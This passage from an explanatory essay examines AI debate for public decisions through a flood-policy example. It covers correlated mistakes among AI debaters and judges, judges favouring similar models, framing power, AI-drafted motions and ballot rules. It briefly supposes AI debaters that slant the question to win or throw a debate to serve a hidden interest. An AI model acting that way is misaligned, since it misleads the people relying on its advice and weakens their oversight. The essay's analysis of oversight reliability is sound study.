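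A single official is a dictator in Dietrich's sense, so the theorem doesn't imply that the clerk can manipulate her in this way. But she can have a similar problem if she is uncertain. Suppose she hears a debate on each of two premises and decides that each has a 70% chance of being true. She rules for the wall in both debates, but if the premises are independent, the chance that both are true is only 49%. With ten premises that she considers 90% likely, the chance that all are true is 35%. She can avoid the mistake by recording a probability for each claim instead of a verdict.

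### Mistakes that both debaters share

The debaters may never dispute a false claim if both believe it. Suppose the case for the wall uses a steel price from three years ago, and both AI systems learned that price from the same reports. Neither will challenge it, and the committee may take their silence as confirmation.

Let m be the chance that a debater misses a particular mistake, and φ the correlation between the two debaters' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the debaters always miss the same things. The chance that both miss the mistake is

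m² + φm(1 − m)

If two debaters each miss one mistake in five, both will miss the same mistake 4% of the time when their errors are independent. If they have identical blind spots, that rises to 20%, and the second debater catches nothing the first missed.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the other set, covering 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Popular wrong answers could account for some of this agreement, but two debaters would be just as likely to share those errors.

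Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether models become more alike as they improve. Good models agree often simply because they are often right, so the researchers corrected for this. If two models agree on a share c of questions and would agree on a share e by chance, given their accuracy, their similarity is

(c − e)/(1 − e)

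Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

An AI judge can also share the debaters' mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that all nine AI judges they tested gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. A judge may be least helpful when a debater is most confident. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated 96% of a grading system's most confident mistakes, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance.

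These studies measure how models answer questions or grade answers, not how well they find faults in an opponent's case. A debater that wins by finding a mistake may search more carefully than a model taking a test, and might check the steel price even with no reason to doubt it. Debaters' misses could therefore be less correlated than these figures suggest, but a debater with only four statements has little reason to use one on a claim that looks right.

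### Different companies, or a human

Choosing the two debaters from different companies helps, though how much varies. In Kim and colleagues' larger set of models, two models from the same company were 6.6 percentage points more likely to share a wrong answer than otherwise similar models from different companies. In the smaller set, the difference was only 2.2 points. In both sets, pairs of more accurate models were more alike even when they came from different companies, so a town that picks the best model from each of two companies may get less variety than it expects.

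*SynthAVE* (2026) measured the mistakes of 21 AI judges that checked product labels. The mistakes had an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If two debaters each missed one mistake in five, with the same correlations, 12.5% of mistakes would get past both debaters if they shared a family and 9.4% if they didn't. Using debaters from different families would remove about a quarter of the shared misses, but if their misses were independent, only 4% of mistakes would get past both.

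Adding more models has a limited effect. With n models and an average correlation of φ, the panel provides about as much independent evidence as

n/(1 + (n − 1)φ)

separate judges. By this formula, the 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were worth about 2.6 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine models on a reasoning test were worth about 2.2, and that adding any number of similar models could never raise this above 2.6.

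Giving the same model different roles is even less reliable. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) had one model act as an advocate, a domain expert and a sceptic while checking claims against evidence. The advocate's and expert's mistakes correlated at 0.67 or higher on every set of claims. The sceptic was fairly independent of the advocate on two of the four sets, but not on the others. A sceptic may therefore be worth including, but the committee shouldn't count the three roles as three separate opinions.

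Models from different companies argue more than copies of the same model. In Qian's two-member committees, when members were told to test each other's positions, copies of the same model leaned towards disagreement in 12% of replies, compared with 43.7% for models from different companies. But members of both kinds of committee kept their original answers more than 90% of the time. That may not matter when a separate judge decides, since the judge can learn from an objection that the other debater ignores.

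A human challenger might share fewer of an AI advisor's blind spots than a second AI would. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared AI models with committees of three people on a set of safety judgments. The people were about as accurate as the AI (62.5% against 65.3%), but the correlation between human and AI mistakes was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between a Claude model and a Gemini model. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found a larger gap when people and AI models tried to detect fake images in legal evidence. The correlation was 0.66 to 0.84 between AI models, and 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models.

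People and AI systems can still fail on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that breast lesions hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and AI errors tended to go in the same direction, and that telling the model to think differently from people didn't reliably change this.

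Even a fully independent challenger won't help much if it is often wrong. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a pair of AI models and a panel of 48 experts each judged 89 proposals for management research. The AI models misjudged 33 proposals and the experts misjudged 52. Both misjudged the same 20, almost exactly the number to expect if their mistakes were independent. The experts made too many mistakes of their own to catch most of the models' mistakes.

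The same limit applies to a human who challenges AI debaters. The challenger may need to be better than the judge at spotting errors, as the successful critics were in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. A resident of the lowest streets probably can't find an error in a model of the river's flow, but she may know that water reached her door in a year when the flood map shows her street as dry. Neither AI system could learn this from the map. She can object only if she sees the map, and the debaters may never mention it if they both accept it.

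## Who should hold the power to frame, and under what rules

In most of the flood examples, the clerk has abused her power to frame the debate, so the town might want to give the job to somebody else. It has at least six candidates:

| Framer | What it could gain | What it knows best | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official who will decide | Support for a policy she already prefers | Which outcomes she could defend | Voters, or whoever appointed her |
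| The agency that commissions the advice | A bigger budget or an easier job | Costs, past failures and the law | The official and the legislature |
| The company that built the AI | More business and lighter regulation | How its model reacts to wording | Customers, regulators and courts |
| The AI advisors | A question they can win | The published evidence | Only the people who run them |
| The political opposition | A defeat for the government | What the government would rather not discuss | Voters |
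| An independent office | Very little, except a larger role | How people read questions | The legislature that funds it |

Whether the official benefits from framing the question fairly depends on why she wants a debate. A mayor who doesn't know what to do about the river has good reason to be fair, because a rigged debate wouldn't help her decide. She also knows better than anyone what evidence would change her mind. But if she has already chosen the wall and wants support for it, she gains from having it debated against a weak alternative, and the public can't easily tell which motive she has.

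The agency usually knows most about the options, which is a good reason to let it write the first draft. But it also has a stake in the answer, just as the highway department in Romer and Rosenthal's model gains when its old bridge is falling down.

The company can test how its model reacts to thousands of small changes in wording, which a town clerk can't easily do. It can also influence the framing without seeing the town's question, because it writes the default instructions and designs the form that the clerk fills in. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a small number of people make many of the important choices in building AI systems, although the results affect many more.

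The conflict of interest is worst when the debate is about the company's own industry. OpenAI once offered grants for public deliberation about AI, and its call for proposals included a list of suggested questions. The Democracy Technologies opinion piece *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes* asks whether anyone would trust a process on regulating oil companies if an oil company had paid for it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends open-source public platforms for deliberation, partly so that public bodies depend less on vendors. A town using such a platform could read the default instructions, but someone would still have to write them.

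AI advisors may have read every published flood plan, so they are less likely than the clerk to miss an option. But a debater trained to win has a reason to choose a question that favors its side. The town could avoid this by having an AI outside the debate choose the question. That AI's mistakes would still spread further than a clerk's, because a popular model that tends to leave out buyouts could mislead every town that uses it, not just one.

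The opposition has the strongest reason to look for what the framer left out. But it isn't neutral, and it might prefer a debate that embarrasses the mayor to one that protects the town. Many small towns also have no organised opposition, and the people with the most to lose from a wall may live downstream, where they can't vote in the town's elections.

The remaining option is an independent office. Jane Suiter, who studies citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that an independent body should set the agenda and the questions for public deliberation. She also wants organisers to be open about who decided to hold the process, and why at that time. An independent office has no reason to want a wall, but it knows little about rivers, and it is only as independent as the people who appoint its staff. The UK's Electoral Commission tests how a referendum question is worded but doesn't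 choose the options, and an office with the same powers could approve a fairly worded question that left out the wetlands.

None of the six both knows the options well and is indifferent to the result. The town would probably do best to let the agency write the first draft and give the others ways to change it.

### AI already drafts motions

AI systems already have some of this power, because politicians use them to write the proposals that legislatures debate. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) looked for AI-written passages in motions (members' proposals) from the Swedish parliament.

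To train a detector of AI-written text, researchers had a language model summarise each of 1,400 motions from before chatbots and then write a new motion from the summary. They assumed that a politician would start with a few key points. The detector gives each word and pair of words a weight, which is positive if it is more common in the AI versions, and adds up the weights, so anyone can see why it flagged a passage.

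The researchers then ran the detector on 13,565 motions submitted between autumn 2021 and April 2026. In the 2025–26 session, 9.4% of motions contained at least one paragraph it classed as AI-written, up from 1.7% in 2022–23. When run on whole motions, it classed 6.5% as AI-written. The researchers also searched for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "language model", checked every match by hand, and found no motion that disclosed any use of AI.

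The detector also flagged a paragraph in about 1% of motions from 2021–22, before ChatGPT came out. Correcting for false alarms at that rate lowers the latest figure to about 8.5%, although the detector probably also misses some AI text. The figures leave out motions under 2,000 characters, and the very long lists of short motions may have been written differently.

The detector recognises a style of writing, so it can't show who chose the policy. One member might decide what to propose and ask a chatbot to write it up, which still lets the chatbot choose the wording. Another might ask the chatbot what to propose, and so let it choose the policy.

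The Inter-Parliamentary Union advises parliaments to label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version used, but its guidelines aren't binding. Binding EU transparency rules came into force on 2 August 2026, after the period covered by the study's data. In Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*, Suvanto warns that the rules are rather vague and exempt AI used only for editing. A member who had a chatbot expand three rough sentences into two polished pages might well call that editing.

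### A right to add an option

In Switzerland, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a national vote on a change to the constitution, called a popular initiative. The Federal Assembly, the national parliament, can put a counter-proposal on the same ballot. Under the *Federal Act of 17 December 1976 on Political Rights*, voters then answer three questions:

1. Do they prefer the initiative to the current law?
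2. Do they prefer the counter-proposal to the current law?
3. Which of the two should become law if both are accepted?

Voters may answer yes to both of the first two questions. The three options make three pairs, and the ballot asks about each pair. An option that beats both of the others therefore wins, though a constitutional change also needs a majority of cantons.

A recent example is the Swiss vote of 8 March 2026, described in the government's *Cash initiative and counter-proposal*. The Swiss Freedom Movement wanted the constitution to guarantee the availability of cash, and the government offered its own version. Bloomberg's *Swiss Put Cash Into Constitution to Guard Against Its Demise* (2026) reports that the initiative got 45.6% and the counter-proposal more than 73%. *Swiss reject “cash initiative” but support constitutional guarantee of cash supply* (Šedová, 2026) reports that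 62.63% preferred the counter-proposal on the third question. This didn't affect the result, because the initiative had already failed. Swissinfo reports that the movement's leader, Richard Koller, told Swiss broadcaster SRF the outcome was still a success because cash was now in the constitution.

Voters must be able to vote yes to both an initiative and its counter-proposal. Before Liechtenstein had this right, its parliament could defeat an initiative by adding a similar counter-proposal, as the Liechtenstein National Administration's *The "double yes"* explains. The two proposals split the yes vote, so neither got a majority and the law stayed as it was.

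The same thing could have happened in the Swiss cash vote. In the worst case, all of the 37.37% who preferred the initiative also supported the counter-proposal. If people could have voted for only one proposal, the counter-proposal would then have kept only about 36% of the vote, and Switzerland would have rejected both versions of a change that nearly three-quarters of voters wanted.

In the flood committee, this right would stop the clerk from getting the wall chosen by comparing it only with doing nothing, because any member could add the wetlands to the ballot. Under the members' original rankings, in which the wetlands beat every other policy, the wall and the wetlands would each beat doing nothing by 9 to 0, and the wetlands would beat the wall by 6 to 3 in the third question.

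The outcome depends heavily on who may add options, and how many. In Switzerland, only the Federal Assembly can add a counter-proposal to an initiative. If the flood committee allowed only one addition and a supporter of buyouts chose it, she would add buyouts, which also beat the wall by 6 to 3, and the wetlands would stay off the ballot.

The town could let everyone add options instead, but the ballot would soon become too long. Comparing every pair of n options takes n(n − 1)/2 questions, so three options need three questions and ten need 45. AI makes new options easy to write, so someone who wanted to bury the wetlands option could submit a dozen slightly different walls. The town could require, say, five residents to sign each addition, but that would also exclude a good idea with only one supporter.

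### A judge who rewrites the question

If the committee thinks the clerk has asked the wrong question, it could write another one. The best-known precedent is the Citizens United case. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, had made a documentary critical of Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on cable television shortly before the 2008 primaries. A federal law barred corporations, including nonprofits, from paying for such broadcasts out of their general funds.

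The U.S. Supreme Court's *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2009) lists the four questions that the group Citizens United originally asked, such as whether the law treated a feature-length film like a political advertisement. The Court heard arguments in March 2009. On 29 June, it ordered a second hearing on the much larger question of whether to overrule one earlier decision and part of another that had upheld limits on corporate political spending. In January 2010, it did so by five votes to four.

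*The Origins of Supreme Court Question Selection* describes this as a question "that nobody had asked", which is slightly too strong. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the dissent, acknowledged that Citizens United had asked the Court in a later brief to overrule the first decision. But Citizens United sought an exemption only for groups like itself, funded overwhelmingly by individuals, and it had dropped its broader challenge in the lower court.

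In Justia's *Citizens United v. FEC, 558 U.S. 310* (2010), the majority gave serious reasons for widening the case. It found that Citizens United's narrower arguments failed under a fair reading of the law. It also argued that settling the law's limits one case at a time would take years, and that people would be afraid to speak in the meantime. A judge who can't widen the question may have to apply a rule she thinks is wrong. In *Gideon v. Wainwright*, the Court added the question of whether to reconsider an earlier decision, then established that poor defendants have a right to a lawyer in serious criminal cases.

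Stevens replied that five justices disliked the limits of the case, so "they changed the case to give themselves an opportunity to change the law". He also made a practical objection that applies directly to AI debate. The Court had no evidence about how the law affected companies and unions of all kinds, which the two sides could have collected if the broader question had been part of the case from the start.

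The Court did give the parties ten weeks between the order and the second hearing. AI debaters could rewrite their arguments in minutes, but they would still need new evidence. If the flood committee changes its question from the wall to the wetlands halfway through the evening, somebody may have to survey the soil upstream before the debate can continue.

The debaters also can't do much about a question they think the judge shouldn't ask. *Supplemental Briefs in Citizens United* (Moore, 2009) reports that the government's lawyers argued that the case was unsuitable for overruling the earlier decisions. The same justices who had asked the question decided whether to accept this argument.

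A judge's question can also reveal her likely answer. In *Asked and answered*, Wermiel reviews several cases in which the justices wrote or selected the questions, and finds that they usually answered yes. He also notes that no published rule specifies who writes the new questions, or whether adding one takes four or five of the nine justices. Johnson (2023) presents data strongly suggesting that choosing its own questions makes the Court more political and more divided. Some of that pattern may arise because the justices rewrite questions in cases that would have divided them anyway.

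The practice continued in *Louisiana v. Callais*, a case about a congressional map. After hearing arguments in March 2025, the Court ordered a second hearing on a new question, whether the state had violated the Constitution by deliberately creating a second district with a majority of minority voters. Bomboy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering*, reports that in April 2026 the Court struck down the map and narrowed the Voting Rights Act, which that question hadn't mentioned.

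The flood committee could limit this power by letting the judge reject a question without writing the next one. A judge who wanted the wall could still reject every question that threatened it, but she would have to do so openly and more than once. If she could also rule that neither side has a good enough answer, she would have less need to rewrite the question.

### Letting each side write a question

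Each side could instead write its own question. At the US Supreme Court, one side already does, because the party that lost in the lower court normally drafts the questions. These questions are rarely neutral. In one of its four, Citizens United asked whether the disclosure rules were an unconstitutional burden on its advertisements, and then gave several reasons why they were. In another, it contrasted a documentary sold on DVD and accompanied by a book with mere broadcast "ads" (its quotation marks).

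If the flood committee got one question from each debater, it would at least see two slants instead of one. But it would still have to choose one question, or answer both and risk contradicting itself.

It might work better to have one AI write the question and the other choose which side to defend, much as one child cuts a cake and the other picks a slice. If the first AI asks whether the town should build a wall or do nothing, the second will defend the wall and almost certainly win. The first AI therefore has a reason to write a question on which either side could win.

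This works only if the debaters don't care which policy the town adopts. An AI that works for the wall's builders would accept a likely defeat in the debate if it meant the town got a wall. An evenly matched question also isn't necessarily useful, since both policies could be terrible.

The two sides may also agree on what to leave out. The wetlands option would beat both the wall and buyouts, so supporters of each of those policies would rather face the other than face the wetlands option. Neither side has any reason to mention the wetlands, however they divide the drafting.

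### Running the debate several times

Courts sometimes hear a case again on a new question. In 1953, the Supreme Court ordered a second round of argument in *Brown v. Board of Education* on the original intent of the Fourteenth Amendment and the Court's power to desegregate schools. In 1954, after ruling that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, it ordered a third round on remedies. Each new question moved the case forward, so the justices never compared answers to different versions of the same question.

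AI systems make that comparison easy. A town could run the same debate in front of an AI judge under five framings, changing the wording, the default or the rival policy each time. If the wall wins all five, the committee has some reason to think the framing didn't decide the result.

The danger is that someone will run five debates and publish one. Suppose the wall wins under 40% of reasonable framings, and the results are independent. The chance that it wins at least one debate out of five is

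1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%

A mayor who picks the best result can therefore nearly always announce a victory for the wall. The committee can prevent this by fixing the number of debates beforehand and setting how many the wall must win. Requiring it to win all five would be too strict, because even a policy that wins in 90% of framings would pass only 59% of the time. With a threshold of four, that policy passes 92% of the time, and the one that wins in 40% of framings passes only 9% of the time.

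The calculation assumes that the framings are a fair sample. If none of the five includes the wetlands, the wall could win every time even if six members rank it third. The committee could ask each of its nine members to write one framing, which would make it much harder for one person to exclude a policy.

Human judges are harder to use for this, because they can't forget the first debate before hearing the second. The town could use AI judges for the repeated debates, then hold one debate for the committee that focuses on whatever changed the verdict. But a framing that makes no difference to an AI judge may still influence people, who don't share its lean towards "no".

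### The debate about the question

All these rules face the same objection. If the clerk might have asked a slanted question, the committee could first hold a debate about which question to ask. But somebody has to word that debate too, and decide which questions are on its list. A third debate could settle the terms of the second, and so on forever. In practice, each rule stops this regress at some point:

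| Rule | Where the regress stops | Who then holds the power |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may add an option | The deadline for additions | Whoever sets the deadline and the entry rules |
| One body may add an option | That body's choice | The body, such as the Swiss parliament |
| The judge may rewrite the question | The judge's final wording | The judge, or a majority of a committee |
| Each side drafts a question | The choice of the two sides | Whoever chose the sides |
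| Several framings | The list of framings | Whoever writes the list |
| Publication | The published record | The framer, until readers can force a change |

Voting on the question can create the same problem in that vote. In the flood committee's majority cycle, each order of debates leads to a different policy. Suppose the members vote on the order, knowing which policy each one leads to. Six will prefer the order that leads to the wall over the one that leads to the wetlands, six will prefer the wetlands order over the buyouts order, and six will prefer the buyouts order over the wall order. This is a majority cycle over the orders, so whoever arranges that vote can choose the policy.

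The regress is much less serious when one policy beats all the others. With the original rankings, at least six members would vote for a question that leads to the wetlands over any question that leads elsewhere. They only need someone to put such a question on the list. An open right to add options is therefore more valuable than the other rules in the table, despite the trouble it causes with long ballots.

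Another way to stop the regress is to fix the procedure before anyone knows what the dispute will be. Swiss law had set out the three questions years before the cash initiative, so nobody could have designed them to help or harm that proposal. The people who write a general rule still have power, but they can't easily foresee which policies it will favour. For example, a town could decide long before the next flood that every flood debate must include the four policies with the most signatures.

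Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council, advised by experts, could decide how much weight each group's preferences should get in developing an AI system. A town could give a council of residents a similar say over its debates. Somebody would still have to choose the council's members and write its instructions, but that person would find it harder to steer the town towards a wall than the clerk does now, because the council might use its power in unexpected ways. The regress objection therefore shows that no rule can remove the power to frame, but some rules give it to people with less reason to misuse it or less ability to predict the result.

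### Giving the AI advisors the credit

Suppose the mayor wants the wall. She makes doing nothing the only alternative and gives both debaters the old flood map as an agreed fact, and the wall wins. She then announces that two independent AI systems debated the town's flood policy and the wall won. People may find this more convincing than her own opinion, because the AI systems don't own land by the river or need votes. She can also blame the advice if the wall later fails.

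Stevens made a similar complaint about the majority in Citizens United, which had written that "we are asked to reconsider" an earlier decision. He thought "we have asked ourselves" would be more accurate.

His readers could check this because the Court had published both sets of questions. Its page on the case shows the group's four original questions, the new one, and the dates of the order and the hearings. This is a good start for a town, but it doesn't show who proposed the new question or who wrote it. A fuller record of the flood debate would include:

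- every draft of the question, with its author and date
- every policy that anyone proposed, and who removed it and why
- the default and the agreed facts, and who supplied them
- the full instructions to the debaters and the judge, and the versions of the models
- the result of every run, including any trial runs.

The mayor should have to publish everything except the results before the debate begins, so that she can't invent her reasons afterwards. Any announcement should also name the alternatives the winning policy beat. Far fewer people would be impressed by the committee's preference for the wall if the mayor's announcement had said that the only alternative she allowed was doing nothing.

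The record can list only the policies that somebody proposed. If nobody thinks of the wetlands, or if the mayor's staff abandon the idea in conversation, the record won't include it. The town could reduce this problem by inviting written proposals for a week before the debate and publishing all of them.

The mayor could also try framings privately on her own account until one worked, then enter only that one in the record. The Swedish motions suggest that politicians won't volunteer this kind of information, and a detector for AI-written prose can't find a debate that somebody ran at home. A stronger rule would give the verdict official standing only if the record is complete, and would let anyone rerun the debate from the published instructions with one change. An opponent could then put the wetlands back in the instructions and publish the new result before the committee votes.
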